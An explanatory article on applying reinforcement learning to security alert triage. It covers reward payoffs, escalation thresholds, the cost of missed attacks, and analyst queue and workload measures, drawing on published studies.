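# Reinforcement learning for security alert triage: reward design, analyst feedback and the balance between false alarms and missed attacks

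## Alert triage as a learning problem

Security alert triage is a security team's first decision on whether to close an alert from its detection tools, look into it further, or escalate it to an analyst for investigation. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to triage because detection tools raise more alerts than people can examine, and most of those alerts turn out not to be attacks.

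### From detection to verdict

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks, either in-house or as a hired service. Some of its alerts come from intrusion detection systems, which compare network traffic with the signatures of known attacks. Others come from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on laptops and servers. This software records which programs start and what they access, and raises an alert when the activity looks hostile. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects the logs and alerts from all these tools in one searchable place, and uses its own rules to raise further alerts when events from different sources fit a pattern.

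Analysts usually work in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which tier 1 triages alerts, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for hidden attackers and does forensic work.

An alert from November 2025 shows what tier 1 has to do. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes the alert, which came from a university SOC where the researchers worked as entry-level analysts. A detection rule had matched encrypted traffic between a machine on the campus network and an outside address that the rule linked to a backdoor's command server. A language-model agent built by the researchers pulled the matching traffic from the SIEM, then checked VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many antivirus engines.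 Of 95 engines, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the IP address. The agent found the machine's internal address in a second log store, used another log to identify the device that had that address at the time, and looked up the owner's name in the staff directory. The report concluded that an attacker had probably compromised the machine, and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain. A student analyst does the same kind of lookups by hand, in tools that are not connected to one another.

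Most investigations are shorter than that and end with the analyst closing the alert. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues recorded five junior analysts at a commercial SOC thinking aloud through 400 investigations. The median investigation took four actions, or eight for alerts from successful attacks. Analysts at that SOC escalate signs of a successful attack and dismiss the rest: false positives, benign scans, minor policy violations and failed attempts on internet-facing machines. In 24 investigations, a "404" reply, meaning the requested page did not exist, was enough reason to dismiss the alert.

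An escalated alert gets a second look, but Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed one may never be looked at again. A wrong closure can therefore leave an attacker at work unnoticed.

### How many alerts, and how many minutes

SOCs rarely publish figures on their alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, provides the most detailed public measurement, covering 115.6 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The daily average was about 134,700 until August 2020 and about 25,000 from December 2020 on. An automatic blocker handled 44.9% of the later alerts, which left about 13,764 a day for a SOC of nine people. At ten minutes each, these would take roughly 2,300 hours of work a day, compared with the 72 hours that nine people on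 eight-hour shifts can provide.

Yang and colleagues also sorted the later alerts by cause. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of them and failed attempts for 27%. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched the activity it was written to detect but the organisation had a legitimate reason for that activity, such as a retiring server with a weak encryption key. The researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%. So at least 76% of the alerts needed no investigation, though few came from a broken detector. The data come from one research centre with an unusually open network and exclude endpoint alerts.

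Alert volume varies widely between sites. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) found no standard benchmark for it, and cites a median of about 100 alerts a day as well as reports of well over ten thousand from individual SOCs. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single tool in one enterprise raised 15,060 alerts in a week that included a simulated attack. The share of real threats varies even more. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026), half of the 74,909 production alerts were threats. That share is far higher than one in ten thousand because the study counted only alerts with an analyst's verdict, while the lower figure covers nearly everything a network monitor produced. Any claim about a triage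 system's accuracy therefore depends on which kind of alert stream it was tested on.

There is little reliable data on how long it takes to triage an alert. Banstola and colleagues took 9 to 18 minutes to triage a ticket by hand, but they timed only eight tickets and had already worked through four of them with the agent's help. The other four averaged about 16 minutes. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, report 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert at a very large internet company, though elsewhere they give the same range as the time their tool saves. Casoria and colleagues had to assume 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. Ten minutes per alert is a reasonable figure, but only for rough calculations.

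### Counting the errors

A triage verdict has four possible outcomes. Escalating a real attack is a true positive, and closing a harmless alert is a true negative. Escalating a harmless alert is a false positive, and closing a real attack is a false negative, or missed detection.

Three ratios summarise triage results. Recall is the share of real threats that the system catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that it wrongly escalates. Precision is the share of verdicts of one kind that are right. A precision figure always needs to name the verdict, because precision can differ widely between "malicious" and "benign" verdicts.

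In a SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 50 are real, a triage system with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would catch 45 of the real alerts. It would also escalate about 498 of the 9,950 harmless ones.

| | Escalated | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack (50) | 45 | 5 |
| Harmless (9,950) | about 498 | about 9,452 |

Analysts receive about 543 alerts and find a real attack in 45 of them, so the precision of the "malicious" verdicts is 8.3%. The "benign" verdicts are right 99.95% of the time, but nobody will look at the five attacks among them. Overall accuracy is about 95%, lower than the 99.5% that a program would score by closing every alert unread.

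Ndichu and colleagues trace this problem to the security researcher Stefan Axelsson, who showed that when attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector overwhelms its users with false alarms. Raising recall barely helps, since catching all 50 attacks would raise precision to only about 9%. To make half of the escalations real, the system would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to 0.45%. In the supercomputing centre's data, where one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, a system with the 5% rate would send analysts about 500 harmless alerts for each real one.

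### Triage in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The state is the situation in which the agent must act. For triage, it covers the alert's own fields (which rule matched, how severe, which machines, what hour), the evidence gathered so far and, in some designs, the length of the queue. It also includes whether the alert reflects a real attack, which the agent cannot observe. The agent's actions are to close the alert, query another log or escalate. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action. It might be positive for escalating a real attack and negative for closing one, and choosing these values is a problem in itself.

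Rewards can arrive late, so the agent maximises a discounted total,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that an agent makes four queries at a cost of 1 each and then reaches a correct verdict worth 10. With γ at 0.9 the sequence is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73 + 6.56, or about 3.1, and investigating pays. With γ at 0 only the first term survives. The sequence is then worth −1, and an agent that can close the alert for nothing will never query anything.

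Three training algorithms recur in work on triage. One is deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate, for each action in a given state, the discounted total reward from taking it and acting well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the highest estimate for any action in the next state. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

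Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. It makes an action more likely when the result was better than a second network, the critic, predicted, and less likely when it was worse. Its objective removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in a single update, which discourages large policy changes based on one lucky batch.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), often used to train language models, does not use a critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

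### One decision per alert

The simplest approach is to treat each alert as a separate problem, known as a contextual bandit. The policy observes the alert, takes one action and receives one reward, and its action doesn't affect the next alert. Ghifiardi and Rachman took this approach, setting the discount factor γ to 0 and using PPO to train a policy that reads a 128-number summary of an alert and picks one of four actions, including escalation and containment.

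When an analyst has labelled every past alert, a contextual bandit is close to cost-sensitive classification, which is supervised learning with a set penalty for each kind of error. The label reveals the reward for every action, including those not taken, so exploration is unnecessary. A classifier can estimate the probability of an attack, and the rewards then determine the probability above which to escalate. Triage research has long taken a similar approach. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on teams of language-model agents, describes the classical approach as supervised prioritisation or ranking from past analyst decisions, and reports that such systems reduce workload with few missed attacks.

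Reinforcement learning is more useful when some alerts are unlabeled. A SOC learns whether an alert was a real attack only if someone examines it, and a bandit algorithm can occasionally send an analyst a doubtful alert to learn from the answer. Ghifiardi and Rachman gave up this advantage by training on a fixed archive.

Ghifiardi and Rachman's results give little support to the bandit. They measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen benign alert. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and the PPO policy got 0.488. An isolation forest, which looks for statistical outliers and uses no labels, got 0.713. A logistic regression got 0.798, but it had the labels and a different set of features, so it serves as a ceiling rather than a fair comparison. Ghifiardi and Rachman answer that they trained the policy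 on a reward, not on the labels, and that single alerts are the wrong unit because the 74,909 alerts share only 503 distinct feature patterns. When they ranked groups of identical alerts instead, the 32 groups that PPO ranked highest contained no benign alerts. That is hard to reconcile with its top 10,487 single alerts, about half of which were benign.

In the same paper, the category that the SIEM's fixed rules had assigned to each alert separated threats from benign alerts on its own with an AUC of 0.995. Ghifiardi and Rachman acknowledge that past analyst verdicts may have shaped those rules, in which case the category already contains part of the answer. Either way, where such a field exists, a lookup table can classify most alerts correctly, and any learning method can add little.

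### Investigations and queues

The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when each action changes what the agent knows before it takes the next. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) splits an investigation into two choices, what to query next and when to stop, and works through an example in a simulated network. An alert reports a spike in failed logins and web errors, with nine possible explanations, each with probability 0.111. The agent first checks the source addresses and finds nothing unusual, which leaves four explanations at about 0.24 each. It then checks the access pattern, which leaves three at about 0.33. Finally, it reads the configuration of an administration panel and finds the panel open to the internet without a password. This raises the probability of that explanation to 0.966, and the investigation stops. A one-shot classifier would have had to choose an explanation from the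 alert alone.

The order of queries matters because they differ in cost and in how much information they provide. A threat-intelligence lookup returns "malicious" for three of the attacks in that network, so it does not distinguish between them. Small language models chose queries badly on their own. One made worse choices than random selection, and another selected a further query in all 3,389 of its decisions and never reached a verdict.

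Liu and Wang fixed most of this without reinforcement learning. Their controller uses cases with known causes to count how often each query returns each answer, then picks the query expected to remove the most uncertainty per unit of cost. It completed 91.7% of cases without a language model. For a SOC that can build such tables, this is a strong and much simpler alternative to a reinforcement learning agent. Reinforcement learning has more to offer where nobody can list the possible causes in advance, or where a query is worth making only because it leads to a better one, since the controller's rule covers only one step at a time.

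Tsegai and colleagues also got a large gain by changing only the procedure. They had language-model agents investigate 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded logs, 225 of them from an attack. Agents organised in each of five common ways missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, often because they treated an empty search result as grounds to close the alert. A new procedure used separate agents to gather evidence, challenge the proposed verdict and rule on it. With the same underlying model, it cut the misses to 3.1%.

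Two detection rules that produced no benign alerts in the sample accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. A list of rule numbers, drawn up from past verdicts on that network, would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false positives. The experiment adequately compares ways of investigating alerts, but it cannot show that investigating them works better than classifying them.

Training an agent to investigate is also harder than training one to classify. *I2C-GRPO* (2026) trains a small language model to triage alerts about denial-of-service floods, and each training attempt is a whole investigation ending in a verdict. Each attempt takes a lot of computation, and because the reward comes only at the end, it is hard to tell which steps earned it.

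The other link between decisions is the analysts' time. In the example of 10,000 alerts, the 543 escalations need about 90 hours at ten minutes each. Six analysts on eight-hour shifts can examine only 288 of them. If they pick at random, they will reach about 24 of the 45 real attacks, which lowers the system's effective recall from 90% to 48%. Each escalation therefore uses time that may be better spent on a later alert, and a bandit with γ = 0 cannot account for this.

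The value of a slot also changes with the time of day. At the supercomputing centre, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during the working day. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a database server there at 03:42. The first alert came at 03:44, and an analyst cut the machine off at 07:11, after it had set off 1,100 alerts. A policy that tracks the queue, the shift and what the same machine did a few minutes ago could in principle learn to reserve capacity for such nights and to treat the 1,100 alerts as one problem.

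Fixed heuristics can also rank alerts without training data. Uetz and colleagues scored alerts with five of them, including how rare the alert type is and how many different rules had matched on the same machine, so that analysts can start with the highest-scoring alerts and work down until their time runs out. Across eight datasets, the method's average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity label. A learned policy for allocating analysts' time is worth training only if it outperforms this ranking, not just an unsorted queue.

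## Payoffs for right and wrong verdicts

The designer of a triage policy has to decide how much each outcome of a verdict is worth, whether the policy judges one alert at a time or plans a whole shift. The simplest reward is a table of four payoffs: R_TP for escalating a real attack, R_FN for closing a real attack, R_FP for escalating a harmless alert and R_TN for closing a harmless alert.

### From four payoffs to one threshold

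Suppose an alert has probability p of being a real attack. Escalating it earns p·R_TP + (1 − p)·R_FP on average, and closing it earns p·R_FN + (1 − p)·R_TN. Escalating is the better choice when

p·(R_TP − R_FN) > (1 − p)·(R_TN − R_FP)

Each bracket is the gap between the right verdict and the wrong one, on the left for a real attack and on the right for a harmless alert. Solving for p gives the threshold:

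p > (R_TN − R_FP) / [(R_TN − R_FP) + (R_TP − R_FN)]

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same rule for costs. Decisions depend on the four payoffs only through this one number, so doubling every payoff, or adding 5 to all of them, changes no decision. Elkan also requires both gaps to be positive. If escalating had a higher payoff than closing for harmless alerts as well as for attacks, the best policy would be to escalate everything.

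Two invented tables show the range:

| Table | R_TP | R_FN | R_FP | R_TN | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall-oriented | +1 | −5 | −1 | +1 | 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25 |
| False-positive-averse | +1 | −1 | −5 | +1 | 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75 |

If an alert has a 40% chance of being real, an agent that has perfectly learned the first table escalates it, while one that has learned the second closes it.

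Raising R_TN, the payoff for a correct closure, by 1 has the same effect on the threshold as making the false-positive penalty 1 point harsher. In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 daily alerts are real, and the triage system catches 45 attacks and escalates about 498 harmless alerts. If a catch scores +1, a miss −20, a false positive −1 and a correct closure 0, the threshold is 1/22, or 4.5%. The system scores about −553 a day, and a program that closes every alert unread scores −1,000.

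If each correct closure also receives a reward of +1, the threshold nearly doubles, to 2/23 or 8.7%. Closing everything now outscores the system, 8,950 to about 8,899, even though the penalty for a miss is still 20 times the penalty for a false positive.

A published reward shows the same effect. In *SA-DRL*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) trained agents to label programs as ransomware or benign, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict, −2 for a miss and −0.5 for a false positive. A miss therefore scores 3 points less than a correct verdict, and a false positive scores 1.5 points less. The effective ratio is 2:1, as they also calculate, so the threshold is 1/3. The 4:1 ratio they state compares only the two penalties and would put the threshold at 1/5.

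That table reduced misses compared with a symmetric one (+1 for right, −1 for wrong). In the configuration Ferdous and colleagues selected, misses fell from 14 to 8 per 1,000 ransomware samples, a drop of 43%, while false positives rose from 7 to 9 per 1,000 benign samples. The average miss rate across all configurations fell from 3.0% to 2.2%, a drop of about 26%. The average is the better guide because they chose the configuration for its low miss rate on the same samples used for the reported results.

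### Four reward profiles, one agent

In *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting*, Sahay, Eapen and colleagues (2026) trained the same agent on four payoff tables. They split network traffic into five-minute windows and summarised each by its port numbers, byte counts, addresses and protocols. They then used PPO to train a small neural network to choose between "contain" and "allow".

In this system, "contain" works as an escalation. A separate anomaly detector assigns each flagged window a priority, and high-priority traffic goes to language-model agents, which assess it and write search queries. A human analyst makes the final decision to block.

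The four profiles differ as follows:

- Profile A is recall-oriented. It rewards both kinds of correct verdict equally and penalises a miss more than a false positive.
- Profile B is false-positive-averse. It penalises a false positive more than a miss and pays a significant reward for leaving harmless traffic alone.
- Profile C sets intermediate penalties for both errors.
- Profile D uses a balanced table related to C's and adds random noise to every reward.

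Sahay and colleagues don't give the payoff values, even in the appendix, so the four thresholds are unknown. They tested the profiles on two datasets. One came from a simulation in which a single machine scanned and flooded a Windows computer, and has about 300,000 records. The other is part of Boss of the SOC, a public dataset from the SIEM vendor Splunk, and has about 12,000 records after cleaning. Precision here is the share of "malicious" verdicts that were correct.

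| Profile | Simulated: precision | Simulated: recall | Boss of the SOC: precision | Boss of the SOC: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recall-oriented | 0.636 | 0.998 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| B, false-positive-averse | 0.976 | 0.495 | about 0.85 | 0.873 |
| C, balanced | 0.645 | 0.998 | 0.830 | 0.744 |
| D, balanced with noise | 0.926 | 0.696 | about 0.82 | about 0.82 |

On the simulated traffic, A and B behaved as their payoffs suggest. For every 100 malicious windows, A missed almost none and raised about 57 false positives, while B missed about 50 and raised about one. Since B raised about 56 fewer false positives but missed about 50 more attacks, any SOC that considers a miss even slightly worse than a false positive should prefer A.

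The workload figures don't show this difference. All four profiles cut the traffic forwarded to the language model by about 63 to 65%, so a manager who looked only at that number couldn't tell an agent that caught nearly everything from one that missed half. The similar cuts are also strange, because the precision and recall figures imply that A flagged about three times as many windows as B. The anomaly-based priority may have evened out the volumes, or the flagged windows may have held very different amounts of traffic. Sahay and colleagues don't explain why the cuts are so similar.

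The payoffs explain the results for profiles C and D less well. C was meant to be a compromise but behaved almost exactly like A. D adds noise that averages out to zero, so if its underlying payoffs match C's, the best policy is the same for both. Yet C missed almost no attacks and D missed 30%. Sahay and colleagues credit the noise with making the policy more robust. A simpler explanation is that the outcome of a training run depends heavily on chance, which may also account for some of the difference between A and B. The simulation was also an easy test because the agent saw source addresses and the attacks all came from one machine.

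### Why the cautious profile caught more

On Boss of the SOC, by contrast, Profile B, which penalizes false positives heavily, had the highest recall of the four profiles. Sahay and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which they say lets the agent identify malicious activity with high confidence. That might explain high precision but not high recall, and the same profile had by far the lowest recall on the simulated traffic.

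For a fixed set of probability estimates, raising the threshold cannot increase recall. If B's threshold is higher than A's, B can catch more only because training produced a different network, with better estimates or a policy closer to the optimum. That could easily happen with so little data. Sahay and colleagues grouped 12,000 records into five-minute windows, which left fewer examples, and then split those by time into training and test folds. The gap between 0.85 and 0.873 is also small given how unstable the results are. B's regret, a measure of how far its rewards fell short of the best possible, averaged 2.59 with a standard deviation across folds of 3.06.

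Ferdous and colleagues provide separate evidence that PPO can fall well short of the optimum on small datasets. On their 2,000 samples, PPO missed 2.5% of ransomware on average with the table that penalised misses more. Double deep Q-learning, a variant of deep Q-learning that reduces overestimated values, missed 2.0% with the symmetric table, so the choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of payoffs.

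The threshold formula describes the policy that earns the most reward, but training may not find that policy, so the reversal doesn't refute the formula. A SOC therefore has to measure recall after training instead of inferring it from the payoffs.

### Comparing policies on one scale

Sahay and colleagues also rank the profiles by regret (the reward for the correct verdict minus the reward received) and by decision cost (the reward with its sign reversed). On Boss of the SOC, the mean regret per window was 1.36 for D, 1.47 for A, 1.68 for C and 2.59 for B. C and D had the lowest decision costs, at about −0.79 each, compared with −0.53 for A and −0.25 for B. Sahay and colleagues conclude that the balanced profiles are more efficient.

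These numbers can't be used to rank the profiles, because each profile has its own reward units. Adding the mean reward to the mean regret gives the reward a perfect agent would have received per window: 2.00 under A, 2.84 under B, 2.47 under C and 2.15 under D. A's total is probably 2.00 because A gave +2 for every correct verdict. If Sahay and colleagues had halved every payoff in B, the best policy would have stayed the same, but B's regret for any given set of verdicts would have halved.

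A fair comparison requires scoring all four policies with the same payoff table. One such table could give a penalty of 10 for a miss, 1 for a false positive and 0 for a correct verdict. Based on the precision and recall figures, the total penalty per 100 malicious windows on Boss of the SOC would then be about 142 for B, 165 for A, 198 for D and 271 for C. This moves B from last place to first. B also beats D under any other penalties, because it had fewer misses and fewer false positives.

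### Thresholds without reinforcement learning

When past alerts are labelled, a classifier with a threshold can replace the bandit. Elkan recommends training the classifier on the data as they are, then applying the payoffs to its probability estimates. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 10% of the alerts scored at 0.1 are real. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that a calibrated classifier needs only a new threshold when the payoffs change. An agent trained on the payoffs would have to be retrained.

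In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tested this approach on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labelled network traffic. They set the penalty for a miss at 10 and for a false positive at 1, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.0909. They compared this with the usual threshold of 0.5 and with 0.7, which represents analysts who act only on high confidence.

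| Classifier | Threshold | Misses | False positives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0909, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 0.0909, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

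With the random forest, the new rule removed more than 99% of the misses and added about 6,000 false positives. That is a much larger change than Ferdous and colleagues got from a new reward, and it didn't require retraining the classifier. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe their method as aligning the trust signals that analysts see, but no analysts took part. The simulation amounts to applying different cut-offs to the same scores. It also includes a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55, which has no effect here because the threshold of 0.0909 already escalates all of those alerts.

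Chowdhury and Tanvir changed the calibration and the threshold together, so the contribution of each is unclear. They also don't report the penalty for escalating every alert. The classifier should have to outperform that crude policy, which is hard to beat when attacks are common and a miss is penalized ten times as heavily as a false positive.

A threshold also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a classifier was trained on data in which half the examples were attacks, and is now used in a SOC where attacks make up a share b of alerts. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the classifier's odds by b/(1 − b), provided that attacks and harmless alerts each still look as they did in training. At b = 0.5%, a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 9 to 199, which is a probability of 4.3%.

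This correction is impossible for an agent that outputs only a verdict. Half of Ferdous and colleagues' samples were ransomware. If their agent had learned its table perfectly and then moved to a stream with 0.5% attacks, it would still flag anything with a real attack probability above about 0.25%. That threshold treats a miss as 398 times as bad as a false positive, although the agent's payoffs make it only twice as bad.

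Thresholds can also vary by alert. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a separate threshold for each record, which would let a SOC escalate at a lower probability for a payment server than for a test laptop. It also describes choosing the threshold with the lowest total cost on held-out data instead of using the formula, which helps when a model ranks alerts well but its probabilities are inaccurate. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold can't guarantee error rates when calibration is poor, and proposes letting the model abstain on uncertain cases.

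The ransomware experiment was in effect a contextual bandit. Ferdous and colleagues state that the agent's verdict never affected which sample came next, and the lowest discount factor worked best. Their best agent missed fewer samples than a logistic regression (0.8% against 2.5%) but raised more false positives (0.9% against 0.6%). They didn't test whether lowering the regression's threshold would have closed the gap in missed samples.

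### Estimating the cost of a miss

The threshold is only as good as the cost ratio used to set it, and the published ratios are mostly guesses. Chowdhury and Tanvir call 10:1 representative. Ferdous and colleagues say their ratio is deliberately conservative, partly because extreme penalties can destabilise training.

An organisation could base the payoffs on financial costs. Suppose an analyst costs $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on an alert, so each escalation costs $10. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. That average comes from 602 organisations that had suffered a breach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026). Most missed alerts don't lead to a breach, since the attack may fail or another alert may expose it. If one miss in 1,000 leads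 to a breach, the expected loss per miss is $4,990.

The payoffs, measured from one baseline, are then 0 for closing a harmless alert, −10 for any escalation and −4,990 for closing a real attack. This assumes that escalating an attack prevents the whole loss. The threshold is 10/4,990, or 0.2%, and the ratio is about 500:1. The guess of one in 1,000 matters as much as the cost of a breach, and only a SOC's own incident records can improve on it.

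All payoffs should be measured from the same baseline. Elkan shows how easy this is to get wrong, using a well-known table for bank loans in which refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0, though the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. In triage, the equivalent mistake is to credit the agent with $4,990 for catching an attack and also charge it $4,990 for missing one, which counts the same loss twice and halves the threshold.

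Managers who distrust the dollar figures can instead decide how many harmless alerts an analyst should work through to catch one more real attack. If they choose 200, the threshold is 1/201.

Some researchers think missed attacks get too much emphasis. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) argues that SOCs lose money through wasted attention, not through missed attacks, and its agent escalates only alerts above a strict confidence level. The argument is plausible for routine spending. At $10 each, 498 false positives a day cost about $1.8 million a year, as much as one average breach every two years and nine months. But the escalation threshold depends on what one more escalation costs and what it might prevent, not on these totals. *SENTINEL-RL* doesn't rely on the argument alone, since its agent must also escalate any alert it is highly uncertain about.

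### When a miss has no stable price

A more serious objection is that the average loss may be meaningless. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) estimates a median loss of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million. A few enormous losses pull the mean above 90% of all losses, and 0.17% of events cost more than $1 billion.

In the example above, using the median loss would give an expected loss per miss of $108 and a threshold of 9.3%. Since 8.3% of the triage system's escalations are real, they would not be worth their cost on average. Using the mean of the same distribution of losses would give a threshold of 0.06%.

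*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) goes further, finding that most cyber losses follow distributions with an infinite mean. Extreme losses are then so frequent that the average never settles, however many incidents one collects. By contrast, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, found a finite mean in complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie. For one company the disagreement matters less than it seems, because a company can't lose more than it is worth (though its customers may lose more). But even a finite average can be too unstable to use for setting a threshold.

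A very low threshold also requires very accurate calibration. To distinguish a group of alerts with a 0.06% chance of being real from a group with a 0.2% chance, a SOC would need thousands of labelled alerts from each, and most SOCs have few confirmed attacks of any kind.

Some designs do not set a penalty for each kind of error. The reward in *I2C-GRPO* scores how well each investigative step captures the insights that experts consider important, and the paper leaves the consequences of errors to future work. *REFINE* (2026) requires a recall of 1.0 and maximises accuracy within that constraint.

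In a busy SOC, though, the cost of a miss may have little effect on which alerts get examined. The triage system in the example escalates 543 alerts a day, and six analysts can examine 288. Even at a threshold of 0.2%, the escalated alerts are well worth examining on average, so the limit is the analysts' time. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) notes that a threshold based on costs alone ignores the data, and adjusts the threshold to fit the available resources. When the analysts are fully occupied, the best policy is to examine the 288 alerts with the highest expected loss. If all misses cost the same, these are the 288 alerts most likely to be real, whether a miss costs $108 or $16,848. If the costs differ, the SOC needs to know only how much worse a miss is on one machine than on another, which is far easier to judge than the dollar cost of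 a catastrophic miss.

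## Rewards for speed and analyst workload

A table of four payoffs does not account for time. An agent gets the same reward for catching an attack after two days as after two minutes, and the same reward for an escalation that joins a queue of hundreds as for one that reaches an idle analyst. Designers therefore add reward terms for delay, backlog or analysts' hours, but a policy can do well on one of these terms by doing badly on another.

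### Clocks and counts

Time to first look runs from the alert until an analyst or a program opens it. Time to verdict runs until the alert is closed or escalated. Time to containment runs until the attacker loses access, for example because an analyst isolates the machine. In the night-time break-in at the supercomputing centre, containment came almost three and a half hours after the first alert. An agent that opened and escalated that alert within two minutes would have done very well on the first two measures, but the attacker would have kept access just as long if no analyst had read the escalation before morning.

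Faster verdicts can slow containment. In the earlier example, the triage system escalates 255 more alerts a day than the six analysts can examine. If they work in order of arrival, an alert escalated after a week waits more than six days for an analyst, even though the system may have reached its verdict in seconds.

Workload has its own measures, including the backlog, which is the number of alerts waiting at a given moment. Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision. A SOC can also estimate analyst hours from shift records and ticket timestamps. An agent can improve all three measures by closing more alerts, whether or not they are harmless.

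Published rewards sometimes blur these distinctions. Ghifiardi and Rachman give coverage a weight of 0.6 and speed and false positives 0.2 each, but later in the same paper they assign the three weights to detection, benign escalations and workload. Speed and workload are different, and an agent that judges archived alerts one at a time can't learn about either because it has no queue.

### The SOC as a queue

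Other research has analysts judge the alerts and uses reinforcement learning to manage their time. *Dynamic Scheduling of Cybersecurity Analysts for Minimizing Risk Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesan, Jajodia and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to schedule on-call analysts to keep the risk from unexamined alerts below a limit.

*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes and stress-tests a later on-call agent, developed with the US Army Research Laboratory. In the simulation, about 1,919 alerts arrive each hour, and the regular analysts can inspect 1,920, at 15 seconds each. This first sort is much shorter than the ten-minute investigations in the earlier examples.

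- **State:** the backlog, the hours left in a two-week schedule, and the remaining budget of extra inspections. The budget starts at 28,800, or 120 analyst-hours.
- **Action:** how many extra inspections to buy this hour, in blocks of 60 and up to 2,400.
- **Reward:** a penalty for backlog plus a credit for unspent budget. The penalty is 0 up to 1,175 waiting alerts and rises in a straight line to 1 at 4,350. The SOC equates these backlogs with average waits of one and four hours, and considers anything over four hours unacceptable.

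The credit for unspent budget was there only to speed up training, so the researchers left it out when they measured performance.

A simple rule did almost as well as the agent. Whenever the backlog passes a set level, the rule adds enough inspections to bring it back down. Shah, Sinha and colleagues tested both against a simulated attacker who could send as many extra alerts as the budget could cover. In the worst run, waits reached two to three hours with the agent and three to four hours with the rule. They consider the rule a competitive candidate for deployment because people can understand it.

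When staffing is this close to demand, small changes in alert volume have a large effect on the queue. With random arrivals and a fixed inspection time, the long-run average number of waiting alerts is ρ² / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the arrival rate divided by capacity. The formula gives about 959 waiting alerts at 1,919 arrivals an hour, but 47 at 1,900. An agent that safely closed 19 more alerts an hour, or 1% of the total, would therefore eventually shrink the queue by 95%. In a SOC with plenty of spare capacity, the same closures would barely shorten it. The value of saving an analyst's minute thus depends on how close the SOC is to capacity, but most rewards give that minute a constant weight.

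*Adaptive Alert Management for Balancing Optimal Performance among Distributed CSOCs* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2020) extends the same group's approach to organisations with several SOCs. It simulates three sites with 10, 15 and 15 analysts. The state is the backlog at each site, and the action is the number of alerts to move between each pair of sites. (Ndichu and colleagues describe the agent as assigning queue positions and learning from analysts' outcomes, which doesn't match the original paper.) The sites' performance measure is the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its investigation, over the alerts investigated in a given hour. It leaves out alerts still in the queue and the time spent on containment, which the study doesn't cover.

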